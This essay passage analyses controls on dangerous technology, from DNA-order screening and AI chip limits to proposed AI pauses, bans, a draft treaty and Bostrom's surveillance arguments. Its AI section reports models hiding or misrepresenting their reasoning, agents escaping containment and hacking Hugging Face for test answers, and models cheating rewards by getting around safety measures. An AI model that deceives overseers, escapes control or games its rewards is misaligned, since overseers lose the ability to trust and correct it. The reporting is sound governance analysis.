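Like the NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA, the American approach leaves a gap because it does not cover anyone who does not need public money. The European proposal would bind companies regardless of who their customers are, just as the 1990 embryo law binds every clinic in Britain.

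Screening also depends on software recognising what is dangerous, and AI has made this harder. In October 2025 Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues at Microsoft and several partner organisations reported in Science that AI design tools could produce altered versions of toxins and other harmful proteins that screening software often missed. They generated more than 70,000 such designs on a computer from 72 known proteins and tested them against four screening programs. They told the suppliers before publishing and helped to improve the programs. The updated versions caught about 97 percent of the designs that seemed most likely to work.

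The researchers did not make any of the proteins, so nobody knows how many would have been harmful. Designs that look right on a computer often fail in the laboratory. The study is therefore better evidence of a weakness in the software than of a new weapon. It also shows an advantage of controlling a few suppliers, since a handful of software updates improved the screening of orders from many laboratories. No training course or code of conduct could have reached so many people so quickly. The researchers restricted access to their most sensitive data, as Kurzweil and Joy had wanted for the 1918 influenza genome.

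Many people might want to do harm with uranium, precursor chemicals or made-to-order DNA, but relatively few can supply them. This helps to explain where state control has worked best. For anyone who has to order DNA, the suppliers play much the same part as the central server in Kurzweil's broadcast architecture.

This kind of control lasts only as long as the input stays scarce. Uranium has stayed scarce enough for inspectors to keep track of most of it for decades, but DNA may become too easy to make for that. Benchtop machines already let laboratories make short pieces of DNA, and manufacturers are working on machines that make longer pieces. If these machines become cheap and common, regulators will have to oversee their makers or owners instead of a few mail-order firms. Both the 2024 American framework and the European proposal include the manufacturers, who could build screening into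 the machines before selling them.

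## Artificial intelligence, 2023 to 2026: conscience, company limits and bans proposed at once

The chips needed to train the strongest AI models are harder to make than DNA, and only a few firms can manufacture them, so governments have few suppliers to control. Joy had feared intelligent robots, and Bostrom had mentioned a race to build AI as a possible Type 2a vulnerability, in which powerful actors do damage because each gains by going ahead. Between 2023 and 2026, researchers, companies and governments all tried to hold AI back or proposed ways to do it.

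### A scarce input that goes further every year

Dario Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from January 2026, calls chips and the tools for making them the greatest bottleneck to powerful AI. Amodei runs Anthropic, one of the leading American developers. A rough calculation shows why a large training run is hard to hide. Suppose a run takes *C* arithmetic operations and lasts *T* seconds, each chip can do *s* operations a second, and training uses a share *u* of that speed. The number of chips is then

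*N* = *C* / (*s* × *u* × *T*)

Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can do about 10^15 operations a second, and large training runs use roughly 40 percent of that. A run of 10^26 operations would occupy about 8,000 of these chips for a year and require a large building and about 10 megawatts of electricity, whereas someone can grow a dangerous organism in an ordinary laboratory.

However, the computation that a dangerous model requires shrinks as methods improve, unlike the 8 kilograms of plutonium that the IAEA looks for. Ho and colleagues estimated in December 2025 that these improvements reduce the computation needed for a given capability about sixfold each year. At that rate, a task that takes 8,000 chips today would take 16 in about three and a half years, even if the chips did not improve. A ban on large clusters would probably slow this progress, since researchers test many of their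 ideas on them, but it could not undo earlier improvements.

A finished model is also a file that people can copy. Meta's LLaMA model leaked onto the internet in March 2023, about a week after the company began sharing it with selected researchers, and nobody could recall it. Amodei expects that the hardware used to train a powerful model could run millions of copies. Controlling chips therefore works best before and during training, and much less well once somebody has released or stolen the model.

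### Employees who leave and employees who warn

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern AI possible, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about its dangers. He told The New York Times that he consoled himself with the usual excuse that somebody else would have done the work if he hadn't. Bostrom had answered this excuse in 2019 by pointing out that even a short delay can be valuable.

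A year later Jan Leike, who co-led a safety team at OpenAI, resigned and said that safety had come second to products. He joined Anthropic within weeks, taking his skills to a competitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, another OpenAI researcher, left without signing an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said it would not enforce such agreements. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies called for better protection for people who warn the public. Joy had asked scientists to speak out even at great personal loss, and these cases show how a company can use an employment contract to increase what they stand to lose.

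In November, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees at the two companies no longer believed they could safely release their strongest internal models. She cited more than two dozen people familiar with the debates, who said that the models had been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests, and that some hid their reasoning or gave misleading accounts of it. Some insiders thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted companies to stop training new models. Employees also feared that executives would put profit before safety.

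The sources were anonymous, and the article gives no figure for the share of staff who agree with them, so it is better evidence that serious doubts exist inside the companies than of how common those doubts are. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage, and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security.

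Anthropic also told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The fission papers were different, because they could do no harm while they were unpublished. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that over a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the AI firm Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment. The models were unreleased. If a model can cause harm while its developers are still testing it, withholding it from the public only partly protects people, and restraint has to begin during training.

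Public warnings may also attract the wrong people. Nielsen suspects that early warnings about AI inspired several power-oriented people to found what became the leading AI companies. This is hard to test, because they might have entered the field anyway for its commercial promise. But it fits his broader point that telling people a dangerous technology is possible can encourage them to look for it.

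### Pausing only if the others pause

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking AI laboratories for a verifiable pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. More than 1,000 industry leaders and scientists signed, including Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, published by Sen. Bernie Sanders' office. The letter called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act. No leading laboratory announced a pause, and no government imposed one. Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, that July.

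Executives have since said they might stop if others did. The same press release quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as saying in January 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew other countries and companies were also pausing. In February Amodei said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did too.

Such conditional offers can leave everyone waiting. Let *b* be a company's benefit from a joint pause, *c* its loss if it pauses while a rival continues, and *q* the probability it assigns to its rivals also pausing. Pausing is worthwhile on average only if *qb* is greater than (1 − *q*)*c*, which means that *q* must exceed *c*/(*b* + *c*). If the loss from pausing alone is nine times the benefit of a joint pause, the company must be more than 90 percent sure that its rivals will pause too. Inspecting its rivals might give it that confidence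 even if their public promises did not.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed the company to pause, whatever its rivals did, if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026 the company dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. In a footnote to his January essay, Amodei had written that the company had learned from the policy how easily it could draw lines that seemed important beforehand and silly in retrospect. That is a good reason to revise the lines, but not to stop committing to unilateral pauses. Competition is a more likely reason, since Amodei also wrote that if one company does not build powerful AI, others will do so nearly as fast.

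On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. To pass each limit, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate, and the limits could change over time. The proposed way of measuring these limits came from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Mills reports that Altman had called Pachocki's proposal the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while.

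The yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gave probability *p*ᵢ to the *i*-th word that actually came next in a text of *n* words, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/*n*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ)

A model that always gave the correct next word a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on capability would set a minimum perplexity, and models could go below it only with further safeguards.

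Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. He published his company's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. For example, a developer might make a model worse at predicting the test text without making it worse at anything dangerous. Kaplan also warned that the limit would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. This objection is serious because the limit could shift effort to a more dangerous method. Reinforcement learning is among the methods that worry the researchers who spoke to Mills, who see models getting better at earning rewards by cheating, including by getting around safety measures.

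Kaplan also wrote that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. So counting operations would also have missed much of the progress. AI developers do not yet agree on how to measure what they would limit, whereas biologists who wanted to pause gene splicing could describe the experiments to avoid.

### Amodei's answer to Joy

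Amodei read Joy's essay when it appeared, and it affected him profoundly. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he quotes Joy's comparison of the new technologies with nuclear weapons and takes a chapter title from Joy's phrase "surprising and terrible empowerment of extreme individuals". In a footnote, he praises the essay as prescient and compassionate but rejects the "relinquishment" of whole areas of technology. Like most of Joy's earlier critics, Amodei reads Joy as calling for a broader relinquishment than the essay's wording requires.

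Amodei adds to Joy's argument that an attack requires both the wish to kill and the ability, and few people have both. Someone who could make a plague is probably a highly trained biologist with a good career and much to lose. Amodei fears that AI will give a disturbed loner the biologist's skill. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that one person in a million has the motive, one in 100,000 has the ability, and the two are independent. A world of 8 billion people would then most likely contain no such attackers (the average would be 0.08). If AI gave everyone the ability, there would be about 8,000. Amodei thinks that motive and ability may currently be negatively correlated, which would make the increase even larger.

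Amodei reports that by mid-2025 Anthropic's measurements suggested that language models might be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several areas relevant to biological weapons. The company then added classifiers, programs that detect and block dangerous answers, which account for nearly 5 percent of the cost of running some models. Amodei worries that competitors could avoid the cost of this self-regulation by removing such protections or never adding them. He also supports compulsory screening of DNA orders, and cites a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study in which 36 of 38 suppliers fulfilled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus.

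Amodei thinks the best objection is that people who could carry out an attack may still not try. The work might take months, and many violent people lack the patience. Pinker had made a similar argument against Rees. Amodei considers this flimsy protection, because one person who does try might be enough.

Amodei relies first on companies, then on laws in democratic countries, and finally on export controls that keep chips from China. He regards stopping or even substantially slowing AI as untenable. He argues that if companies in democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would continue, and nobody could meaningfully enforce an agreement on them. In his view, denying them chips would give democracies a lead of a few years, and they could use some of that time to build AI more carefully. He does see some chance of global restraint on biological weapons, because even dictators do not want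 bioterrorism.

There is a tension in Amodei's argument, because if chips are scarce enough for the United States to hold China back for years, they may also be scarce enough for both countries to verify a joint slowdown. He could reply that the United States can withhold chips without China's cooperation, whereas inspections would require it. But that reply concerns political will and leaves open whether enforcement would be technically possible. Amodei also has a commercial interest in the answer, though he lists AI companies among the actors who might misuse AI to seize power.

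Amodei came to favour stricter regulation during the year. In January he wanted to begin with transparency laws such as California's SB 53, which does not apply to companies with annual revenue under $500 million. In June he wrote that the risks were "clearly here" and called for binding rules modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration's regulation of American aircraft. Developers would have to put their most advanced models through technical testing. In September Anthropic's alignment lead quoted an essay by Amodei on pacing AI development and wrote that progress was quickly becoming too fast to keep safe.

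### What governments have done and what they might do

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. An executive order that month had called for a voluntary framework in which the government could examine leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but an October analysis in Lawfare described the result as a licensing system in practice. The withdrawal shows that a state can act quickly under existing law, but it only restricted who could use the models, and the company still had them.

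Two bills before Congress would intervene earlier. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI. The Department of Energy would collect and publish data about AI data centres, according to the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026). The moratorium would control an input, as screening DNA orders does, but it would leave existing data centres running, and developers could do more with them by using more efficient methods. Amodei had criticised data centre bans in January, saying they would not address the real concerns.

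The second bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* by Sanders and Casar, would forbid any person or organisation to develop or deploy artificial superintelligence. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency has rules and a review process in place. The agency would monitor advanced systems throughout their existence, supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to defeat a shutdown command, and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. Violators could face 20 years in prison, twice the maximum in Britain's embryo law, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty". The sponsors compare the prison sentence with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Congress has not passed the bill.

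Its definition of superintelligence is hard to apply. A system counts if it matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or could do so after easy modification. Some existing models arguably qualify. A system also counts if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, which nobody can safely test directly. An inspector would find it much easier to recognise day 14 of an embryo's development than to decide whether a system meets this definition.

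A ban in one country would not end the race with others, so the sponsors would make international agreements and export controls part of American policy. One model for such an agreement comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the institute called for a global ban on advanced AI development in a 2025 book, and that November the institute published a detailed draft treaty built around a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations and require countries to register and monitor any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips.

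The two limits support each other. By the same formula, 16 chips would need about five years to perform 10^24 operations, so a cluster small enough to escape registration could not quickly complete a forbidden run. The drafters also wanted to ban research that makes training more efficient, because such research would make runs below the limit more dangerous each year. This would be relinquishment of knowledge, as Joy proposed. It is the hardest part to verify, because a researcher can work out a better method on paper, without the electricity use and heat that a cluster produces.

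| | OpenAI's proposed limits | Export-control action, June 2026 | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Draft treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Whom it binds** | Laboratories that agree | Anthropic | Every person and organisation under US law | Member states, and developers under their law |
| **Consent** | Needed | Not needed | Not needed | Needed from states |
| **What somebody watches** | Perplexity, and evidence of safeguards | Access to the company's models | Advanced systems throughout their existence | Chips, training runs and research |
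| **What happens on refusal** | No stated penalty | Penalties under export law | Prison, or the end of the company | Pressure, and in the last resort destruction of hardware |

The treaty comes closest to Baruch's 1946 plan, because its drafters considered what members would do about a country that built a forbidden cluster. As with Baruch's plan, it would be hard to get the leading powers to accept inspection while each suspects the other of wanting to win.

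### Bostrom after the freedom tags

In his recent papers on AI, Bostrom proposes less state control than such a treaty would impose, although his 2019 work on global governance might suggest he would support one. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes that companies develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work, while people and governments around the world buy shares in them. The host government would set safety rules and could halt development until a company met them, but it would promise not to nationalise the company or impose confiscatory taxes on it.

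The aim is to weaken the motive for a race. A rival country that owned shares would gain if the leading company succeeded, so it would have less reason to build its own AGI whatever the consequences. Bostrom also argues that a nationalised American project would exclude the 95.8 percent of humanity who live elsewhere. He acknowledges that shares are very unequally distributed, and that current foreign ownership is too low to make rivals give up their own projects. If AGI brings military power, shares may not compensate a government for being unable to defend itself.

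Bostrom once considered an authority powerful enough to compel every state, but he now thinks a new international body would be slow to create and hard to keep secure. In an introduction for the forum LessWrong, he called his alternative "basically the status quo" and said he did not hold it with great conviction.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, goes further and argues that long delays can cost lives. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal disease, because about 170,000 people die every day and superintelligence might cure ageing. In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left to live without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, if they survive its arrival. If *x* is the probability that it kills everyone, going ahead increases life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any *x* below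 about 97 percent.

A second model allows people to wait while safety research reduces the risk. Let *p* be the initial probability of catastrophe, *r* the continuous rate at which research reduces it, *m*₀ the present annual death rate of 1/40, and *m*₁ the later rate of 1/1,400. The best time to wait is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

or zero if this is negative. If research cuts the risk by 10 percent a year and the initial risk is 20 percent, the best delay is about eight months. At 50 percent it is about nine years, and below about 19 percent the model recommends no delay at all.

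Bostrom gets these results by counting only people alive now, which limits the loss from extinction to their remaining years. Anyone who also values future generations would accept a much longer delay to avoid extinction. In his preface to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says that he set aside an analysis based on minimising existential risk and that other important factors remain. The two papers therefore cannot show that he has abandoned his concerns of 2019, and neither retracts the vulnerable world hypothesis.

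Bostrom still sees value in a short pause late in development, when researchers have a nearly finished system to test. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He compares three ways to arrange the pause. A company that is ahead could use some of its lead to work on safety. This needs no new authority and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. A government moratorium could last longer, but might push the work into the military. An international ban could prevent that if compliance could be verified effectively, but it might become permanent, and enforcing it could lead towards a global totalitarian system.

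The first option depends on somebody having a lead, and Bostrom thought any lead was only a few months. He suggested that if American and Chinese projects were level, the two countries could suspend large training runs for a limited time and let inspectors check that their biggest AI centres were idle. Any activity during a complete shutdown would be suspicious, which is the advantage the consultants of 1946 wanted for uranium. But a shutdown would also stop useful work, so governments could probably not sustain it for long.

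Bostrom also warns that hardware and methods could keep improving during a pause. Progress might then be explosive when the pause ended, or dangerous models might become able to run on consumer hardware, which he thinks would make the technology ungovernable. Nielsen argues that surveillance is more naturally a monopoly than computation is, so he suggests working on "provably beneficial surveillance" instead of relying on every developer to build safe AI. Inspectors can concentrate on a limited number of buildings as long as dangerous AI needs thousands of chips, but if it ever runs on a home computer, a government that still wanted to prevent its use would have to watch people in their homes.

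## Why the remedies became more coercive, and whether they had to

The table compares the three authors on the same four questions about coercion. Bostrom's column describes the measures he thought a vulnerable world would need, but he did not judge whether anyone should build those measures.

| | Joy, 2000 | Rees, 2003 and after | Bostrom, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Whom it binds** | Scientists who accept a code; states that join treaties, and their companies | Scientists who accept a duty; states that cede authority, and their laboratories | Every person and every state |
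| **Consent** | Needed from scientists and states | Needed from scientists and states | Not needed |
| **What somebody watches** | Laboratories, companies and cyberspace | Mainly work on dangerous pathogens | What everybody does, and what states do |
| **What happens on refusal** | No stated penalty | No stated penalty | Arrest for individuals, compulsion for states |

Joy and Rees gave nearly the same answers, though Joy wanted more inspection than Rees did. The remedies became sharply more coercive only with Bostrom, who dropped the need for consent and described what would happen to people who refused.

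### How reliable a promise has to be

One explanation for the more coercive remedies is that voluntary restraint becomes less reliable as more people have to keep it. If each of *n* people independently has a probability *p* of breaking a moratorium, the moratorium holds with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 1 percent, it has a 37 percent chance of holding among 100 people and about a 0.004 percent chance among 1,000. For a 99 percent chance that 10,000 people all comply, *p* would have to be about one in a million.

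The chance that someone breaks a moratorium grows with time, just as it grows with the number of people able to break it. If each of 100 people has a 0.1 percent chance of breaking it in any given year, the moratorium has a 90 percent chance of lasting one year but only a 37 percent chance of lasting ten.

A code of conduct is unlikely to make people reliable to one part in a million, which is a good argument for doing more than asking for promises. But a government does not have to watch everyone, because it can lower either variable in the formula. Surveillance lowers *p* for everybody, while licensing or control of a vital ingredient lowers *n*. If 10,000 people know how to make something but only 100 can get the DNA for it, each of the 100 can be a hundred times less reliable for the same overall safety.

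The result also depends heavily on the assumption that people decide independently. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that a profession's discipline is strong enough for nobody to break the moratorium, and a 10 percent chance that it is weak. If it is weak, each member has a 10 percent chance of breaking the moratorium. Averaged over both cases, each member still has a 1 percent chance of breaking it. But the chance that the moratorium holds among 1,000 members rises from 0.004 percent to 90 percent, because the members tend to keep it or break it together.

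Scientists in one field read the same journals and often depend on the same funders, so their decisions are linked. This may help explain why dozens of laboratories observed the recombinant DNA moratorium of 1974. It also means a whole field can drop a restraint at once, as the influenza researchers did in 2013. The assumption that people decide independently is more realistic for Rees's lone fanatic, who has no colleagues or funder to lose.

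People sometimes influence one another in ways that increase the danger. A laboratory that expects a rival to go ahead has a reason to go first. Bostrom also thinks that a first nuclear attack by an individual would give other people the idea.

### Honest people who disagree

A moratorium can fail even if everyone means well. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine scientists who have accidentally created a form of HIV that spreads through the air. Most of them think publishing the discovery is too risky. One disagrees, perhaps hoping to help people develop defences, and mentions it at a conference, and the details soon become widely known.

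In their model, a project has a true value *V*, which is negative if the project would do more harm than good. Each of *N* people estimates *V* with some random error and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. If *F*(*x*) is the probability that an error is no greater than *x*, the probability that at least one person goes ahead with a harmful project is

*P* = 1 − *F*(−*V*)^*N*

Suppose *V* is −1 and the errors are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A person deciding alone would wrongly go ahead 16 percent of the time. With four people, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50 percent. The most optimistic person in effect decides for all of them, even if the group's average estimate is accurate.

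This is a problem for Joy's oath. An oath might make scientists care more about the public good, but everyone in the model already cares about it. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, a landowner who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859 because he expected them to do little harm. Many other people could have done the same but had not. They also cite Joseph Rotblat, who realised in 1939 that a nuclear chain reaction might be possible and resolved to tell nobody, but confided in colleagues when war broke out.

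People can reduce the unilateralist's curse without coercion. They can share their reasoning, although this may spread the dangerous information. They can also demand a higher estimate of a project's value before acting. If projects are as likely to be good as bad, and their values vary as much as people's errors in estimating them, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that each of four people should act only on an estimate above 1. This rule cuts the probability that somebody goes ahead with the harmful project from about 50 percent to 9 percent. A beneficial project with a value of +1 would still go ahead 94 percent of the time.

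Another option is to defer to a vote or an existing institution while still disagreeing with it. The paper's slogan is "comply in action, defy in thought". The biologists of 1974 did something similar when they postponed experiments until they could decide together. Three years before the vulnerable world paper, Bostrom recommended a norm of deference for a problem that many independent actors create.

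The norm has no effect on people who want to cause destruction, and it could silence the whistleblowers on whom Joy relied. The paper discusses Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War even though most people with access to them would presumably have voted against leaking them. One possible reply is that a potential whistleblower should imagine a vote that includes outsiders, many of whom might have supported Ellsberg's leak.

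Deferring to national law only moves the problem to governments, because the most permissive country then decides for the rest. The unilateralist's curse also works in reverse when any member of a group can block a decision. If each of the 189 members of the Biological Weapons Convention had an independent 1 percent chance of blocking a proposal, they would reach consensus only about 15 percent of the time. This is an argument for letting a majority of states decide, which is still far from giving one authority power over all of them.

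### From the laboratory to the whole population

Restraint has to cover more people as knowledge spreads. Once a result is public, it is too late to control it at the source, so somebody has to watch everyone who could use it.

Bostrom notes that there may be a stage in between, when a new technique still requires special equipment and expertise, so that for several years only people in a certain kind of laboratory could misuse it. Screening applicants for those jobs could then reduce the risk noticeably and give governments time to prepare. But he points out that people who fail the present checks on laboratory staff can look for a country with laxer rules, and that the checks focus on access to organisms, although information and technology increasingly matter more.

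*Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004), by the American appeals judge and legal scholar Richard Posner, provides a useful test of this explanation because one author considers several dangers: asteroid impacts, a particle-accelerator accident, abrupt climate change and bioterrorism. *The Big One*, Parson's (2007) review of the book, compares the remedies. Protection against asteroids requires public money for telescopes and methods of deflection. Posner's main remedy for climate change is a tax on emissions. A government can prevent an accelerator accident by closing a few large public facilities. But the skills needed for bioterrorism cost little to acquire, are widespread and are closely tied to useful research, so the main ways to reduce that risk are restrictions on scientific freedom and on civil liberties in general.

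The most intrusive remedy therefore applies to the danger that many people could each cause alone. The number of people involved does not by itself make that remedy necessary. Billions of people contribute to climate change, but, as Bostrom also observes, emissions take time to build up, so a government can punish polluters afterwards and tolerate a few who escape.

To judge whether governments were doing enough about a risk, Posner divided yearly spending on it by the loss if the disaster happened. The result is the annual probability at which the spending would roughly equal the expected loss. For bioterrorism, he assumed spending of about $2 billion a year and a loss of $1 quadrillion, which included 100 million American deaths, so the probability was two in a million. Parson guessed that the actual probability was between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, and agreed that the country should do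 more. But the method can't show which measures would work or how much liberty to give up for them, and Posner stopped using it when he turned to those questions.

Fifteen years before Bostrom's freedom tags, Posner proposed institutions that involved considerable compulsion. Marginal Revolution's *The economics of catastrophe* (2004) quotes a critical review that lists a "science court" of experts for dangerous government projects, a federal board with the power to forbid research, and an international environmental agency. The bookseller Powell's description of his book adds "unprecedented international cooperation" and a pragmatic attitude to civil liberties.

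Parson thought some increase in police powers might be justified. He pointed out that a catastrophic attack would lead to far harsher restrictions than anyone was then proposing, so people who value liberty also have reason to want prevention. But he was "deeply skeptical" about whom to trust with the decision, because advocates of security had not shown that they would respect civil liberties, and part of the debate would have to happen in secret.

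### Forbidding an invention that nobody has made

A government that knows which technology is dangerous can license the relevant laboratories, watch their suppliers and leave everyone else alone. It cannot do this for a technology nobody has thought of yet. Bostrom wants protection against unknown black balls as well as known ones. Because he cannot specify which people or materials will matter for the unknown ones, he asks for a standing capacity to stop any forbidden act.

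Bostrom's own recommendations support this explanation. For the specific field of biotechnology, he suggests modest first steps, most of which Joy and Rees could have accepted. He turns to universal monitoring only when he looks for a general solution, so a more authoritarian temperament cannot by itself explain why his remedies are more coercive than theirs.

The general solution should be judged only by how much it reduces the risk that narrower measures leave behind. Let *D* be the total risk of devastation, *c* the share of it that comes from technologies people can already name, and *e* the share of that part which targeted rules remove. The remaining risk is *D*(1 − *ce*). To take invented numbers, if *D* is 10 percent, *c* is 70 percent and *e* is 80 percent, the remaining risk is 4.4 percent. Universal surveillance could then reduce the risk by at most 4.4 percentage points, not 10,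 and that smaller benefit would have to outweigh its harms. Nobody knows *c*. Someone who expects the worst inventions to come as a surprise, as nuclear fission did to most people, will set it low and find Bostrom's argument more persuasive.

Bostrom's argument supports only the capacity to suppress acts that a very large majority strongly condemns. But a camera that can record someone building a bomb can also record a political meeting, so keeping to that limit would depend entirely on the people in charge. He mentions milder versions, such as tags only for "individuals of heightened concern", or keeping people under weak suspicion away from dangerous equipment instead of imprisoning them. These would spare most of the population, but officials would again have to know in advance who and what is dangerous.

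### How much the definition settles

Nielsen observes that Bostrom defines the semi-anarchic default condition mostly by the lack of effective preventive policing and effective global governance. If the danger is defined as what happens without policing and governance, it is no surprise that they turn out to be the remedy.

The vulnerable world hypothesis could be false, and sufficiently good defences would make it false. But the way it is defined makes such defences easy to overlook as a remedy. An engineer would create the same problem by calling a town "flood-prone" if the river will eventually destroy it unless it leaves the "wall-less condition". By that definition, every flood-prone town needs a wall, but there may be no real flood-prone towns, and a town with all its houses on stilts would not be one. People could then easily overlook stilts as a remedy, because stilts count as a reason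 why the town was never flood-prone.

The objection only partly succeeds. The definition also allows for changing people's motives or ending invention, and Bostrom had to argue separately against relying on either. On defence, he says that a period of vulnerability can end when protection becomes affordable, although he doubts that this is possible for nuclear weapons.

The wording still influences which remedies come to mind. If someone described the same world as being in a "poorly defended condition", with too few vaccines and dirty indoor air, the obvious response would be public health. Someone who emphasised that companies profit from risky research while other people bear the risk would probably recommend liability law. Bostrom also sets no threshold for the word "sufficiently" in his definition, so after any disaster a supporter could reply that the world had not moved far enough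 from its present order.

### Coercive proposals before 2000, and milder ones since

Several early proposals were already coercive, which suggests that people did not gradually learn that only coercion works. Sundaram (2023), in *Existential Risk and Science Governance*, notes that the philosopher Bertrand Russell called for a world government with a monopoly on military force. Baruch's 1946 plan included penalties that no country could veto. Bostrom's 2002 paper, which accepted military force as a last resort, came out a year before Rees's book. Bostrom's recent proposal for investors to own shares in AI companies is milder than either of his earlier ones.

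A more pessimistic diagnosis does not always lead to a more coercive remedy. In 2006 Rees doubted that even very intrusive surveillance would eliminate the risk, and people have less reason to accept surveillance if they expect less from it. Similarly, Russell favoured world government in theory but also helped to start the Pugwash conferences, which Sundaram describes as a decentralised network of national groups with different methods and sources of funding.

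The apparent steady trend therefore comes largely from choosing three texts and reading them in chronological order. Generality and the spread of knowledge explain the differences better than publication date, because they also fit Posner's four remedies and the contrast within Bostrom's paper.

### Professions, audiences and cheaper cameras

Influences outside the arguments, such as each writer's profession, may also have mattered, but most claims about them are conjecture. An engineer might look for the faulty component, a president of a scientific academy might appeal to professional duty, and a philosopher might prefer a solution that covers every possible case. No source tests whether profession shaped the remedies, and the other examples fit the idea badly. Baruch, for instance, was a financier, yet he proposed harsher penalties than any of these three.

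The remedies may also have become more coercive because they were written for different readers. Many readers of Wired worked in technology and could refuse to do a dangerous job, so an appeal to conscience made sense there. Readers of Global Policy were more likely to study or run institutions. This too is conjecture, and it cannot explain why Joy's Wired article also called for inspectors.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001 made terrorism a central political concern, Posner became impatient with defenders of civil liberties, while Joy became more afraid of a police state. In 2019 Bostrom described the attacks as insignificantly small by the standards of his paper.

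Of the explanations for the more coercive remedies, cheaper sensors have the most support in the texts. Bostrom cites the falling prices of cameras, data transmission, storage and computing, along with AI that can interpret the recordings. He sees surveillance advancing faster than effective global governance, and he thinks societies might drift into near-total monitoring simply because each step is convenient. These developments explain why he could present the surveillance system as affordable. It is less clear whether they led him to favour it, because he had already seen a strong initial case for surveillance technology in 2002, when it cost much more.

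### Defences that work against any number of attackers

Several writers share much of Bostrom's concern but look for remedies that rely less on central power. In his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argued for speeding up technologies that favour defence. He called this approach "d/acc", where the *d* can stand for defensive, decentralised or differential. His examples include cleaner indoor air, better computer security and tools that help people judge what they read.

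Defence has a mathematical advantage over policing when the weapon is a contagious disease. If each patient would infect an average of *R* people, and air filters and other measures block a share *f* of transmission, outbreaks die out when *R*(1 − *f*) is less than 1, or when *f* exceeds 1 − 1/*R*. The measures must therefore block more than two-thirds of transmission if each patient would otherwise infect three people, and more than 90 percent if each would infect ten. Police who missed a third of attackers would be useless against a danger that any one attacker could cause, but filters that missed almost a third of transmission could still end the first kind of outbreak, however many people released the disease.

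Defence could therefore handle some Type 1 vulnerabilities, in which individuals can easily cause mass destruction, though it would not save everyone near a release and the filters would have to be in place beforehand. It would not help against Bostrom's bomb made of glass, metal and a battery. For Type 2a, in which states gain by using a devastating weapon, defence could reduce the danger or increase it. Missile submarines made a first strike less attractive, but a good missile shield could make one safer for the attacker. Clean energy is a promising protection against Type 2b, in which many small harms add up. Type 0, an honest but disastrous mistake, is harder to defend against because nobody has noticed the danger.

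Someone also has to pay for the defences. Nielsen points out that safety is often a public good. People benefit from it whether or not they paid, so markets supply too little. He thinks both Buterin and Bostrom leave this problem unsolved. He suggests taxing technologies for the harm they do to others, possibly including dangerous AI, although anonymous groups without money would be hard to tax. A tax is compulsory, but it requires far less knowledge of people's private lives than a freedom tag does.

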